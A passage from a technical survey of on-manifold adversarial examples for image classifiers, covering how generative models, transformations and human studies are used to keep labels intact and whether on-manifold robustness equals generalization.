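On CIFAR-10, an attack within the first 500 of 3,072 directions reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 12%, compared with 22% for the last 500 and 5.27% for all the directions. When the network had been trained against pixel attacks and the attack used the first or last 1,000 directions, the accuracies were 58.74% and 66.43%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the first directions again did more damage, but they attribute the lower accuracy to the last directions in the sentence that reports these figures.

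The eigenvectors come from one class, but the label is preserved mainly because the distance budget is small. Xiao and colleagues trained the robust network with a Euclidean budget of 0.5. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a change of that length alters each pixel value by only about 0.009. At this scale, adding a pattern typical of deer leaves a faint trace on the photograph and doesn't change the deer's pose.

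The 500-dimensional linear subspace is also only a rough substitute for the manifold, since Salvatore and colleagues estimated that the manifold of one CIFAR-10 class has only 10 to 20 dimensions.

### Transformations that need no generator

When researchers already know some changes that preserve a label, they can search over those changes directly. Stutz and colleagues did this with the six numbers that shift, shear, scale and rotate an image. For an image x and a transformation T with parameters t, the attack solves

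max over t of L(f(T(x; t)), y), subject to ‖t‖∞ ≤ η.

Each pixel of the new image is a weighted average of nearby pixels in the old one, so the attack can follow gradients as before. On FONTS, this search is the same as the attack on the true manifold, because the program made the letters with these transformations.

For real digits, the label depends on knowledge about handwriting rather than on a learned model. A slightly tilted "6" is still a "6", but half a turn makes it a "9", so someone has to choose a safe range for each transformation. The search also can't find the reshaped "5", because no combination of the six numbers can move its strokes relative to one another.

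Preserving the label doesn't guarantee that the image stays on the manifold either. MNIST digits are centred, so a digit shifted towards one corner may be readable but unlike anything in the dataset. Stutz and colleagues explicitly assume that the transformed images belong to the true manifold.

### Learning harmless changes from pairs

Fog and changes in lighting are harder to describe with a few formulas, but cameras and image-editing programs can supply examples. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, start from pairs (x, x̃) in which x̃ is a changed version of x. Their generator g(z, x) takes a code and the original image, without its class, and the learned perturbation set is

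S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }.

The code describes the change, such as a type of blur or the position of a light, while x supplies the picture. Wong and Kolter state two conditions that a good set should meet:

- **Necessary subset:** for each real pair, the set contains some image within a small distance δ of x̃.
- **Sufficient likelihood:** when codes are drawn at random from the allowed region, the model gives x̃ at least a specified average likelihood.

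They prove that a conditional VAE satisfies both if it is trained well enough. The first proof relies on a simple fact about averages. Suppose the generator's average squared error is 0.02 over codes drawn from a normal distribution. Then some code in the central half of that distribution must have a squared error of at most 0.04, because if every code there had a larger error, that half alone would push the average above 0.02.

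During training, however, the codes come from an encoder that receives both x and x̃, whereas the perturbation set uses a distribution that depends only on x. The KL term keeps the two distributions close. If r is the radius that contains a share 1 − α of a standard normal distribution, the theorem guarantees a suitable code within

ε = B · r + √(K₁ + K₂ + …),

with a squared error of at most the average training error divided by 1 − α. Each K limits the divergence for one latent number, and B depends on those limits. As the divergences and the training error approach zero, the necessary radius approaches r and the error approaches zero.

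Wong and Kolter learned one set of image changes from 12 severe corruptions of CIFAR-10 photographs, including fog and blur, and another from 1,000 scenes photographed under 25 lighting conditions. The average distance from a real changed image to the closest image the model could produce was 0.005 for the corruptions and 0.006 for the lighting.

Both conditions concern whether the set covers the real changes, not whether every change in it preserves the label. A set containing every possible image would satisfy the first condition, even though it would allow any "5" to become a "6". The second condition discourages such a set but can't exclude all label changes. A generator that produced an image of another class half the time might only halve the likelihood of the real changes.

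The label therefore depends on the training pairs. A foggy photograph of a horse still has the label "horse" because someone made it from a photograph of a horse, and the model has to generalise this to new codes and images. At the largest latent radius in the corruption experiment, an ordinary network was right 10.1% of the time, about chance for ten classes. A network trained against the learned set reached 55.6%. Some of its remaining errors could be on images that no longer show the original object, and neither condition would detect them.

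### A product of two distributions

A hard boundary around the allowed images is not the only option. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, draw adversarial examples from a product of two distributions. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues of the certified MNIST network or of *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk*.) For an original image x and a target label t,

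p_adv(x′ | x, t) ∝ p_vic(x′ | t) · p_dis(x′ | x).

The victim distribution p_vic is high where the classifier gives the target label. The distance distribution p_dis is high for images close to x in meaning. An image is likely under their product only if both are reasonably large.

A small made-up example shows how the label depends on the second factor. Suppose there are three possible images and the attacker wants the answer "6". The last column is each product divided by the total.

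| Image | p_dis | Victim score | Share of the samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original "5" | 0.70 | 0.01 | 4% |
| Reshaped "5" | 0.29 | 0.60 | 91% |
| Closed gap, now a "6" | 0.01 | 0.99 | 5% |

Most samples are misclassified fives, as intended. But if p_dis were 0.20 for the reshaped "5" and 0.10 for the closed gap, the closed gap's share of samples would rise to 44%. The victim distribution puts more weight on real sixes because a good classifier is confident about them, so p_dis has to exclude them.

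If p_dis is a Gaussian centred on x, the method corresponds to an ordinary attack with a penalty on squared Euclidean distance. Zhang and colleagues replace the Gaussian with a generative model fitted to the individual image. For MNIST, they made rotated, shifted and smoothly distorted copies of one digit and trained an energy-based model on them, which assigns lower energy to more probable images. The changes that p_dis favours therefore depend on the researchers' judgment about which transformations preserve the digit.

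They also chose a victim distribution that stops rewarding the target label once the classifier prefers it. Cross-entropy would keep pushing the image towards a more convincing "6", which could leave a visible trace of a six on the "5".

Five people then classified 1,800 altered digits and recognised the original digit 92.6% of the time. The researchers had adjusted each method so that about 90% of its images still showed the original digit, so this figure mainly confirms the adjustment. Success rates against a network trained to resist pixel attacks give a more useful comparison. The new method fooled the network every time, partly because it discarded failed samples, while three other attacks fooled it 25% to 30% of the time.

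For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a diffusion model on each original photograph. In each of T steps, the model draws a slightly cleaner image from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance Σ. Before each draw, the method estimates the finished image and calculates the direction g that makes the classifier's mistake more likely. It then draws from

N( μ + (c/T) · Σ · g, Σ ),

where c sets the strength of the attack. The diffusion model pulls the image towards variations of the original photograph while the classifier's gradient pulls it towards a mistake. Zhang and colleagues cite several earlier attacks that also combine these two kinds of gradient.

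Raising the strength c from 5 to 20 increased the share of altered photographs that fooled the attacked network from 84.5% to 91.3%. People saw each altered photograph beside the original and tried to pick the altered one. They wrongly chose the original 31.2% of the time at c = 5 and 25.4% at c = 20, compared with the 50% expected if nobody could detect the changes.

This test measures whether the alteration looks natural, not whether the label stayed the same, so flawlessly replacing a hamster with a guinea pig would pass. The ImageNet version therefore assumes that a model fine-tuned on one hamster photograph will produce only hamsters. Unlike in the MNIST experiment, people did not check this assumption.

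### The manifold-anchoring projector

Diffusion models can also be an optional part of attacks that keep a small pixel budget, as in the method Liu, Guo and Gao (2026) introduced in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*. They study transfer attacks, in which an attacker uses one network, the surrogate, to create images that will fool another network whose workings are unknown. They argue that ordinary pixel attacks drift off the data manifold into regions where networks disagree more, and so exploit weaknesses specific to the surrogate.

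Their manifold-anchoring projector P takes an altered image v and ideally returns

P(v) = argmin over u of [ Ψ(u, v) + R(u) ], with u within ε of the original x.

Ψ measures how much u differs from v, and R penalizes leaving the manifold. At each step, the attack calculates the surrogate's loss on P(x + δ) instead of x + δ and changes δ to increase it. A change that the projector removes can't raise the loss, so it doesn't help the attack.

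The default projector only resizes the image. If resizing replaces each block of four pixels with its average, it erases a fine checkerboard that alternately adds and subtracts 0.03 but keeps a patch that adds 0.03 everywhere. Resizing therefore removes some of the speckle typical of pixel attacks, but it contains no information about which objects exist or what they look like. Latent diffusion models, which generate images through a compressed code, can replace resizing and approximate the manifold more closely, though they require more computation.

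Liu and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and 12 victim networks. The resizing projector alone raised the average success rate of a basic attack from 15.24% to 20.21%. Combining it with a method for choosing a better starting perturbation raised the rate to 28.59%. Some diffusion models added another four or five percentage points to the full method's rate. The results support the claim that the method improves transfer, but they don't establish that the final images lie on the manifold.

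The attack returns x + δ, not the projected image, so δ can still contain parts that the projector would have removed. Because the projector receives no class, the attack relies on a budget of 0.03 per pixel to preserve the label, almost the same as the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Replacing resizing with a diffusion model would change which perturbations the attack tends to produce, but it would still rely on the pixel budget to preserve the label.

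### What secures the label in each method

Papers with "manifold" in their titles describe methods with very different safeguards against changing the label. Some methods condition on the class, some limit the distance from the original, and others do neither.

| Method | What the attack changes | What secures the label | Did people check the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stutz and colleagues, VAE-GANs | Code of a test image | Class conditioning | No |
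| Song and colleagues | Code near a random start | Class conditioning | Yes, five votes per image |
| Xiao and colleagues, conditional VAEs | Code of a test image | Class conditioning | No |
| Xiao and colleagues, eigenvectors | Pixels, along leading directions | Distance budget | No |
| Stutz and colleagues, transformations | Shift, shear, scale and rotation | Neither; knowledge of harmless changes | No |
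| Wong and Kolter | Code for a corruption or lighting | Neither; pairs showing the same thing | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, MNIST | Pixels, guided by an energy-based model | Neither; chosen transformations | Yes, five people |
| Zhang and colleagues, ImageNet | Image during diffusion | Neither; a model fitted to the original | No, only whether the image looked altered |
| Liu and colleagues | Pixels, with a projector | Distance budget | No |

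## When the generative approximation changes the label

Stutz and colleagues count every image from their decoder for fives as a "5". But a decoder trained on fives can at best show that some fives look like the image, which means p(x|5) is above zero. The most probable label could still be "6" if sixes look like that more often.

### A perfect decoder can give the wrong label

Suppose that each input is a single number and that two classes, A and B, are equally common. Inputs of class A follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0, 1), and inputs of class B follow N(2, 1). A perfect decoder for class A can simply return its code. If the code has to stay between −2 and 2, as in Stutz and colleagues' attack, the decoder can produce the input 1.5. The densities of the two classes at that point are 0.130 and 0.352, so Bayes' rule gives

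p(A|1.5) = 0.130 / (0.130 + 0.352) = 0.27.

The input came from the decoder for class A, but B is nearly three times as probable.

In this example, the Bayes classifier labels inputs below 1 as A and inputs above 1 as B, and it has no on-manifold adversarial examples. But an attack with a latent budget of 0.3 can push any class A input between 0.7 and 1 over the boundary, and any class B input between 1 and 1.3 over it in the other direction. If each input keeps its original label, the attack succeeds about 10% of the time against the best possible classifier.

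When the classifier is imperfect, only some of the attack's reported successes are real. If the classifier's boundary is moved to 0.9 and the attack stops as soon as the answer changes, it moves class A inputs to just above 0.9. A is still the more probable label there, so the classifier's new answer is a real mistake. The attack moves class B inputs to just below 0.9, where A is also more probable, so the classifier's new answer is correct. About 46% of the reported successes are false.

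If A were three times as common as B, its posterior at 1.5 would be 0.52, and A would be the right label. Both decoders would be unchanged, because each is trained on a single class.

The difference between p(x|y) and p(y|x) stops mattering when the class manifolds never meet and the decoders are exact, which is very nearly true of FONTS with its true generator. Limiting the range of the code can also be enough if the classes overlap only in their tails. For example, with means of 0 and 5, codes between −2 and 2 never reach the halfway point, and class A has a posterior of at least 92% for everything its decoder can produce.

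### One generator for all classes

Stutz and colleagues also trained one VAE-GAN on all the classes together, so that it approximated p(x) instead of p(x|y). Fives and sixes then share a latent space, and a change to the latent code can turn one into the other. Even with the smaller latent budget of 0.1, they found EMNIST digits that changed class. They don't report how often this happened, so the examples show only that a small latent budget doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same.

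Stutz and colleagues then trained classifiers on both unaltered images and these attacked images, which kept their original labels. On both FONTS and EMNIST, these classifiers were slightly less accurate on ordinary test images than normally trained classifiers. They attribute this to the attacked images that had changed class.

The attack used in training probably makes this worse because it keeps searching for all 40 steps, even after the network's answer changes. It can turn a "5" into a clear "6", which the network then learns to label "5".

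A shared generator can also produce classes in the wrong proportions. *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* examines a widely used diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 without labels.

The 2026 paper reports that the model generates horses and cars too often and birds and deer too rarely. Using the model's class proportions as priors in Bayes' rule would therefore favor the label "horse" over "deer" when the other evidence for each is nearly equal.

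### Images that the data would never produce

Training a separate model for each class doesn't guarantee realistic images. Stutz and colleagues published random samples from their class-specific VAE-GANs. Most of the digits and letters have sharp edges and look realistic, but the researchers deliberately included malformed ones, particularly letters. For Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, they acknowledge a visible difference between real images and their on-manifold adversarial examples, which they call the "cost" of approximating the manifold.

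A malformed "A" may still be readable, so this kind of failure doesn't necessarily change which letter people see. But an image that the data distribution never produces isn't an on-manifold adversarial example, and the classifier may have failed because the image was blurred or distorted in an unfamiliar way. A simple precaution is to run the classifier on the reconstructions, dec(enc(x)), before any attack, since mistakes on those images come from the generative model alone.

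### Connected codes and separate classes

More training can't remove every mismatch. A VAE usually draws its codes from one normal distribution, which forms a single connected cloud. A continuous decoder can stretch and bend this cloud but can't split it, so if the real data lie in separate pieces, the decoder has to put some images between them.

Jang, Jha and Jha (2019) make this precise in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*. They assume that each class has its own manifold, that the manifolds don't meet, and that a little noise surrounds each one. They consider the region where the density is at least some threshold λ. If the classes are far enough apart compared with the noise, λ can be chosen so that this region has a separate piece for each class.

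Jang and colleagues prove that if the codes come from a mixture of fewer normal distributions than there are pieces in the data, no continuous generator can reproduce the right number of pieces at that threshold. The generator therefore has a density of at least λ at some point where the true density is below λ.

These in-between images are a problem for an attack on a shared latent space. Along a continuous path of codes from a "5" to a "6", any classifier that labels both ends correctly must change its prediction somewhere. If the two classes are separate, a perfect classifier can make this change among images that are neither digit, but an attack that keeps the label "5" would still count it as an error.

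Jang and colleagues tested the idea on three sets of points in a plane. Models that ignored the class labels and had one normal distribution too few joined the classes with bridges. Models that had one distribution per class and learned each class separately generally kept the classes apart.

The researchers also moved points 0.2 away from the manifolds, at right angles, and searched each model's codes for the one that generated the closest point to each moved point. Ideally, the search would return the original point. The table gives the average distance between the original point and the one the search found.

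| Data | Model that ignores classes | Class-aware model |
|---|---|---|
| Two half-circles | 0.647 | 0.148 |
| Three spirals | 1.523 | 0.443 |
| Two concentric circles | 0.699 | 0.180 |

Bridges explain only part of the difference. The class-aware search also started once on each manifold, whereas the other search could start on the wrong one and get stuck there.

Even one model per class may be too few, because a class can consist of several separate pieces. In FONTS, the letter "A" comes in 1,000 fonts, each with its own six-dimensional surface, but the VAE-GAN for "A" draws its codes from one connected region. A code between two fonts may decode to a letter that belongs to neither font. This could explain the irregular "A" that Stutz and colleagues point out, although they don't discuss its cause.

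### Generators that produce the wrong class

Larger generators take the class as an input but don't always produce the class requested. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, looked for such failures by replacing the whole ImageNet training set with generated images, each labeled with the class requested. They trained a classifier on these images and tested it on real photographs.

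| Training images | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.09% |
| Real photographs, encoded and decoded by VQ-VAE-2 | 69.90% |
| New images from VQ-VAE-2 | 54.83% |
| New images from BigGAN-deep | 42.65% |
| New images from BigGAN-deep, at its least varied setting | 5.11% |

BigGAN-deep was a leading GAN at the time, and VQ-VAE-2 is a more elaborate variant of the VAE. The classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's images recognised none of the real balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners or spatulas in the test set.

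Wrong labels and a lack of variety both lower these scores, so the scores don't measure how often the label is wrong. At the setting in the last row, BigGAN-deep produces images that score very well on a standard measure of quality but are so alike that a classifier learns little from them. The second row is more encouraging for attacks that start from a test image. Encoding and decoding a photograph lowers the score by only about three percentage points, so images near a real photograph's code may be much more reliable than images from random codes.

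*Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) measures more directly how often generated images have the wrong class. It uses a separately trained classifier to label images from class-conditional diffusion models. The classifier's label matched the requested class for 94.1% of the CIFAR-10 images and 65.2% of the images for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

But the classifier also makes mistakes. Classifiers of the same design correctly labeled 95.3% of real CIFAR-10 images and 79.0% of real CIFAR-100 images. If the classifier was equally accurate on generated images, the diffusion models produced the wrong class about 1% of the time for CIFAR-10 and about 17% for CIFAR-100. These are rough estimates, since nobody knows how accurate the classifier was on generated images.

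The generator also learns errors in the training labels. When the researchers added one wrongly labelled image for every ten correct ones, agreement on CIFAR-10 fell to 84.2%. A model that faithfully reproduced the wrong labels would have scored about 85.5%, so the generator had mostly learned the labels it was given, including the errors. A standard measure of image quality stayed fairly stable even when half the labels were wrong, so realistic images are not evidence that the labels are right.

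Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MCLR*, describe a subtler failure. When they gave a diffusion model the same starting noise but different class labels, the images often had similar layouts and weak class-specific features. They model this as leakage between classes:

p_model(x|c) = (1 − η) · p(x|c) + η · p(x).

With ten equally common classes and η = 0.1, 9% of the images requested as fives would come from other digits' distributions. The researchers expect real models' errors to be more complicated.

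Their remedy is extra training that raises the model's density where p(x|c) is greater than p(x) and lowers it elsewhere. In their analysis, if this extra term dominates, the model keeps only images for which p(x|c) > p(x). By Bayes' rule, this is the same as

p(c|x) > p(c),

which means that seeing the image makes class c more probable than it was before. With two equally common classes, c must then have a posterior above 50%, which is exactly what the definition of an on-manifold adversarial example requires. With ten classes, the posterior only has to exceed 10%. A digit that is 30% likely to be a "5" and 60% likely to be a "6" would still pass as a "5".

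Most diffusion models use a related technique, classifier-free guidance, which strengthens class-specific features while the model generates an image. Both techniques should make generated images more likely to match their labels by producing fewer ambiguous images. But ambiguous images are also part of the data manifold, and on Squiggles, the dataset of drawn curves, on-manifold errors were more common near the boundary between classes. An attack that uses a strongly guided generator may therefore miss some of these errors.

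Classes that look alike remain difficult. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) describes steering a model towards the kuvasz, a large white dog. A classifier labelled 30.5% of the results as kuvasz, 20.7% as malamutes and 10.9% as Great Pyrenees. Some of these labels may be wrong, and most people would struggle to tell which.

Text-to-image models can fail more obviously. *Augmented Conditioning Is Enough For Effective Training Image Generation* (2025) shows that a prompt with only the class name sometimes produced a picture of a completely different object. Adding a real training image of the class to the prompt reduced the problem, which is another reason to start an attack from a real image.

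### Checking the label with Bayes' rule

An attacker with a generative model of every class can apply Bayes' rule by calculating p(x′|y) · p(y) for each digit y and keeping the altered image x′ only if the original label has the highest value. In the example with two normal distributions, this check would reject the input 1.5.

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, built classifiers that work this way. (They are a different group from the one that wrote *MCLR*.) A VAE doesn't give p(x|y) directly, because many codes could have produced the same image, so they estimate it from samples:

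1. For each class, draw ten codes z from the encoder.
2. For each code, calculate the model's joint density for the image, the code and the class.
3. Divide by the density with which the encoder proposes that code, which corrects for codes that it proposes more often.
4. Average the ten results, and compare the averages across classes.

On MNIST, these classifiers were more than 98% accurate. On CIFAR-10, the two reported versions were right less than half the time, and a deeper generative model, PixelCNN++, reached 72.4%. Ravuri and Vinyals got 60.05% from an earlier PixelCNN, compared with 92.58% from an ordinary network trained on real images. A check like this is itself a classifier, and it needs to be better than the one it tests. At these accuracies, when a check disagrees with an ordinary network about an unaltered photograph, the network is usually right.

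A generative check can also be fooled by an attack designed for it. With a budget of 0.3 per pixel, such attacks reduced the accuracy of four generative classifiers on MNIST to between 2.3% and 29.7%. But an attacker who targets an ordinary network isn't trying to fool the check. Li and colleagues found that attacks transferred poorly between generative and ordinary classifiers, so the two kinds seem to make partly different mistakes. That makes a generative check better evidence than a second ordinary network.

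This advantage shrinks if the same models both produce the image and check it. Suppose the model of class A had wrongly learned a mean of 1.2 instead of 0. Its decoder would be even more likely to produce the input 1.5, and Bayes' rule would give A a posterior of 52%, so the label would pass the check even though its true posterior is 27%. Checking with separately trained models, preferably of a different type, would reduce this risk.

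Li and colleagues also attacked their MNIST classifiers with a method that keeps the Euclidean distance from the original image small. The images that fooled the classifiers were mainly ambiguous digits, between the original class and the new one. This suggests that the classifiers' boundaries were close to where people would put them, although the researchers judged the digits by eye and didn't ask a panel.

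The same models can also be used to test whether an image looks like real data. Li and colleagues reject an image if either its overall density, p(x), or its joint density with the predicted label is too low. On MNIST, the tests detected altered digits once the changes were large. On photographs of aeroplanes and frogs, they missed changes of 0.1 per pixel that people could see. Ravuri and Vinyals note that such models often assign a higher likelihood to images from outside the dataset than to images from inside it, so a high density is weak evidence that an image is on the manifold.

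Diffusion models have since made generative classifiers more accurate. One common design adds noise to an image, has the model remove the noise once for each possible class, and picks the class that gives the smallest error. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports state-of-the-art accuracy on data that differ from the training set, with models that take about three days to train on one GPU. This result is promising for checking attacked images, which also differ from the training set, but the benchmarks didn't consist of attacked images.

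This takes a lot of computation. On three of its datasets, the paper uses 100 noise samples per class. With ten digits, that means 1,000 runs of the model per image, compared with one for an ordinary classifier. Checking the 400,000 attacked images that Stutz and colleagues could use to train one network would take 400 million runs.

### Asking people

Song and colleagues had people label their generated digits, and more than a tenth of the apparent successes turned out to be false. Few other researchers have done this, and their methods vary. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard procedure for having people evaluate unrestricted adversarial examples made by altering existing images without a norm bound on the pixel changes.

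Their definition replaces the true posterior with P_H(y|x), the distribution of labels that people give an image. The original must have exactly one correct label, and the classifier must get it right. An altered image x′ then has to meet three conditions:

- People's most common label is the same for x′ as for x.
- The classifier gives x′ a different label.
- People rate altered images as about as real as images from the original dataset.

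The first two closely match Stutz and colleagues' definition, with human judgment in place of the data distribution. The third is whether the image looks like real data.

The SCOOTER study tests only the third condition. Participants first had to pass a colour-blindness test and spot an edited image in at least five of six pairs. Each then rated 50 real photographs, 50 altered ones and six attention-check images on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The study collected complete ratings from 346 people.

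A small study might miss a visible difference between real and altered images, yet researchers often conclude that people can't see a change because a study found no significant difference. Fazlija and colleagues instead pass an attack only if the data show that the average ratings of real and altered images differ by no more than 0.2.

They tested six published attacks on 2,966 ImageNet photographs, using a network trained to resist small pixel changes. Three of the attacks change colours, and three use diffusion models.

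| Attack | Type | Altered images that fooled the network | Average rating, real | Average rating, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Colour | 14.2% | 0.92 | −1.06 |
| cAdv | Colour | 30.8% | 0.92 | −1.67 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 92.2% | 1.03 | −1.69 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | 1.00 | −1.39 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | 0.59 | −0.52 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | 0.72 | −1.16 |

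None of the six methods passed. AdvPP, from Zhang and colleagues, draws images from a product of two distributions. It came closest, but its gap of 1.11 is more than five times the allowed difference. ACA searches for adversarial examples along a low-dimensional manifold in a diffusion model's latent space, but it often produced new pictures that only vaguely resembled the originals. Searching a learned manifold therefore didn't ensure that people would accept the images as real.

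The attack images may have looked less realistic than they would have against an ordinary network, because fooling the robust network takes larger changes. The ratings are also averages, so some individual images did pass as real. Even an unrealistic image, such as one of a badly coloured lizard, can keep its label. Nobody asked the participants what the pictures showed, so we can't tell from the study how many images kept their labels.

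Neither GPT-4o nor standard measures of image quality reliably replaced the human participants. Rating images with GPT-4o cost about $5 per attack, compared with about £215 for a human study. The model gave negative ratings to most images from four of the attacks, but to only 29% of those from AdvPP, which people also found hardest to spot. Standard measures of image quality ranked Natural Color Fool first, although people gave it the lowest ratings.

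Human checks are much more practical for measuring a success rate than for training. Suppose an attack has a reported success rate of 30%, and people examine a random sample of 200 successes. If they confirm that 87% are realistic and keep their original label, the corrected rate is about 26%, give or take 1.4 percentage points. With five votes per image on each question, this takes only 1,000 responses about labels and 1,000 about realism.

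## Whether on-manifold robustness is the same thing as generalization

Even after people have checked an attack's successes, it isn't obvious what the success rate measures. Stutz and colleagues think it mostly measures generalization, meaning how well a classifier does on new data from the distribution it was trained on. Their argument has four steps:

1. An on-manifold adversarial example has non-zero probability under the data distribution.
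2. The classifier gives it a label other than the most probable one.
3. Test error counts mistakes on data from that distribution, so the example is an ordinary test error that an attack happened to find.
4. Robustness to on-manifold adversarial examples is therefore "essentially generalization".

If they are right, on-manifold attacks need no special defence, because anything that lowers test error will also stop them.

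### From one mistake to a test error

Step 1 is true of density but not of probability mass. A mistake on a single image therefore adds nothing to the test error.

A network that misclassifies one image usually misclassifies others near it. If it classifies a reshaped "5" as a "6" by a clear margin, it also classifies every sufficiently close image as a "6", because its output varies continuously. If the posterior also varies smoothly, "5" remains the most probable label for nearby images on the manifold. Together these images have positive probability, so a large enough test set would eventually include one. An on-manifold adversarial example therefore implies some avoidable test error, but the rate could be one mistake in a thousand images or one in 10¹⁷.

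A classifier can make errors without having on-manifold adversarial examples. In the invented table of fives and sixes, the Bayes classifier mislabels 200 of 1,000 digits, the fewest possible, but has no on-manifold adversarial examples. Only error above that minimum can correspond to them.

### The average mistake and the nearest one

Test error is the probability that the model misclassifies a random input. An attack searches for a misclassified input within an allowed distance of that one, so its success also depends on how the misclassified inputs are spread out.

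Suppose the data manifold is a loop of length 1, every point on it has the same true label, and an attacker can move a point by 0.005 along the loop. The classifier is wrong on a few evenly spaced stretches:

| Where the classifier is wrong | Test error | Correctly classified points within the attacker's reach of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 stretch of length 0.001 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 stretches of length 0.0001 | 0.1% | 10% |
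| 100 stretches of length 0.00001 | 0.1% | 100% |

More training data could halve the test error in two ways. It could halve the length of every misclassified stretch, which would leave the attack's success rate about the same, or it could remove half of the stretches, which would halve the success rate too. Only experiments can show which happens in a real network. The gap between the test error and the attack's success rate can be wider in high dimensions. On the spheres, for example, the network made no mistakes on 20 million random points, but there were misclassified points close to typical ones.

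Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, gives a general way to describe this. Each point x on the data manifold has an escape energy φ(x), the smallest perturbation that takes it to the classifier's decision boundary. The escape set for a budget δ is

X_δ = { x on the manifold : φ(x) ≤ δ },

and its probability is the share of the data that is vulnerable at that budget. Huang separates this share from the question of whether a particular attack can find its way to the boundary. A measured success rate depends on both, so a weak attack can make a vulnerable classifier look safe. The boundary in this theory is the classifier's own, so crossing it counts as an escape even if the true label changes at the same place.

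Off-manifold adversarial risk can be high even if off-manifold images almost never occur in the data. *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) divides adversarial risk into an on-manifold and an off-manifold part, and treats the off-manifold part as negligible because off-manifold regions have almost no probability mass. But adversarial risk is an average over the images an attacker starts from, not the images the attacker produces. For example, every real digit could have a misclassified speckled copy nearby, even if speckled digits never occur in the data.

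### Success rates plotted against test error

To test their claim, Stutz and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on between 250 and 40,000 images, averaging the results of five networks for each training set size. They compared the networks' test error with the success rate of the attack on latent codes. The success rate is measured only on test images that the network classifies correctly before the attack, so ordinary test errors don't automatically raise it.

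On FONTS and EMNIST, the success rate of on-manifold attacks and the test error fell together as the number of training images grew. The relationship was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, which the researchers attribute to their generative models not producing images close enough to the network's real test errors. On CelebA, where the network classified faces as male or female, the success rate also fell with test error, although most of the altered faces weren't very realistic.

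The relationship between on-manifold robustness and generalization held on CelebA even though the images were visibly off the manifold, so it isn't enough to show that the attack was finding ordinary test errors. It also held with the single generator for all classes, which sometimes changed the true label.

The same pattern appeared with other network designs and other attacks, but its shape depended on the attack. It was roughly linear for projected gradient descent with a Euclidean distance limit, and curved for an attack by Carlini and Wagner that works on the gaps between the network's class scores. If the success rate were the same thing as test error, the choice of attack wouldn't matter.

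By contrast, the success rate of regular attacks with a budget of 0.3 per pixel barely changed with test error, except for networks trained on such attacks. For one network design it stayed near 100%, which leaves little room to detect a change in robustness. Two further checks reduce this concern. On CelebA, the average perturbation size led to the same conclusion. On FONTS and EMNIST, attacks made for a different network succeeded much less often and also led to the same conclusion.

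These results suggest that, with a fixed network design and training method, more data improves accuracy without reducing regular robustness. This finding is also the experimental part of the reply to Tsipras and colleagues.

The results show a strong correlation between test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks, but the two could still be different things, since extra training data could lower both. A stricter test would be to change on-manifold robustness without adding data and measure whether test error also changes.

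### What happens when the label changes

All of these success rates assume that the original label still applies, which only the true generator for FONTS guarantees.

Suppose 5% of test images are so close to another class that the attack can turn them into members of it. A perfect classifier would change its label for each of these images, so the attack's reported success rate would be 5%, although its true success rate would be zero. If better training lowers the true rate on the remaining images tenfold, from 40% to 4%, the reported rate falls only about fivefold, from 43% to about 9%.

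If training has taught a network to keep labeling an image "5" after the attack has turned it into a "6", the attack's reported success rate falls because the network is making a real mistake. An evaluation that also keeps the original label can't detect this mistake.

Test error on ordinary images doesn't have this weakness, because those images have recorded labels. Gains in accuracy on these images are therefore the most reliable evidence that training on on-manifold examples helps.

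### Training on on-manifold adversarial examples

Stutz and colleagues adapted the usual method of training on attacked images. For training images with labels yₙ and latent codes zₙ, on-manifold adversarial training chooses the network's weights w to solve

min over w of Σₙ max over ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η of L(f(dec(zₙ + ζ); w), yₙ).

The inner maximisation searches for the variation of each image that gives the current network the highest loss, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. With a perfect decoder, the inner search finds hard images however rarely they occur in the data, so the network trains on cases that might otherwise never appear in its training set.

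On-manifold adversarial training significantly reduced test error on FONTS with the true generator, especially when there were few training images. The benefit remained when VAE-GANs replaced the true generator. It was smaller but still significant on EMNIST, and it diminished on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, where the manifold was harder to approximate.

Replacing the learned models with shifts, shears, scaling and rotation restored the benefit on both EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and worked better than applying the same transformations at random. Random changes to the latent code weren't effective, so the search for hard cases matters, not just the extra variety.

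Part of the gain comes from knowledge that the training images don't contain. The true FONTS generator encodes which changes leave a letter the same, which a network trained on 250 images would otherwise have to learn from those examples. The improvement therefore shows that realistic, correctly labelled hard cases help a network generalize, but not that robustness to them is the same thing as generalization.

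By contrast, training on regular attacks required roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data as ordinary training to reach the same accuracy on FONTS. Stutz and colleagues suggest this is because the network has to learn the noise patterns as well as the letters.

### Training against both kinds of attack

Photographs are a harder test because nobody knows their manifold. In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by changing the dataset. They trained StyleGAN on photographs from ten broad ImageNet categories, then replaced each photograph with the closest image the generator could produce. All 69,480 training images and 7,200 test images therefore lay exactly on the generator's manifold.

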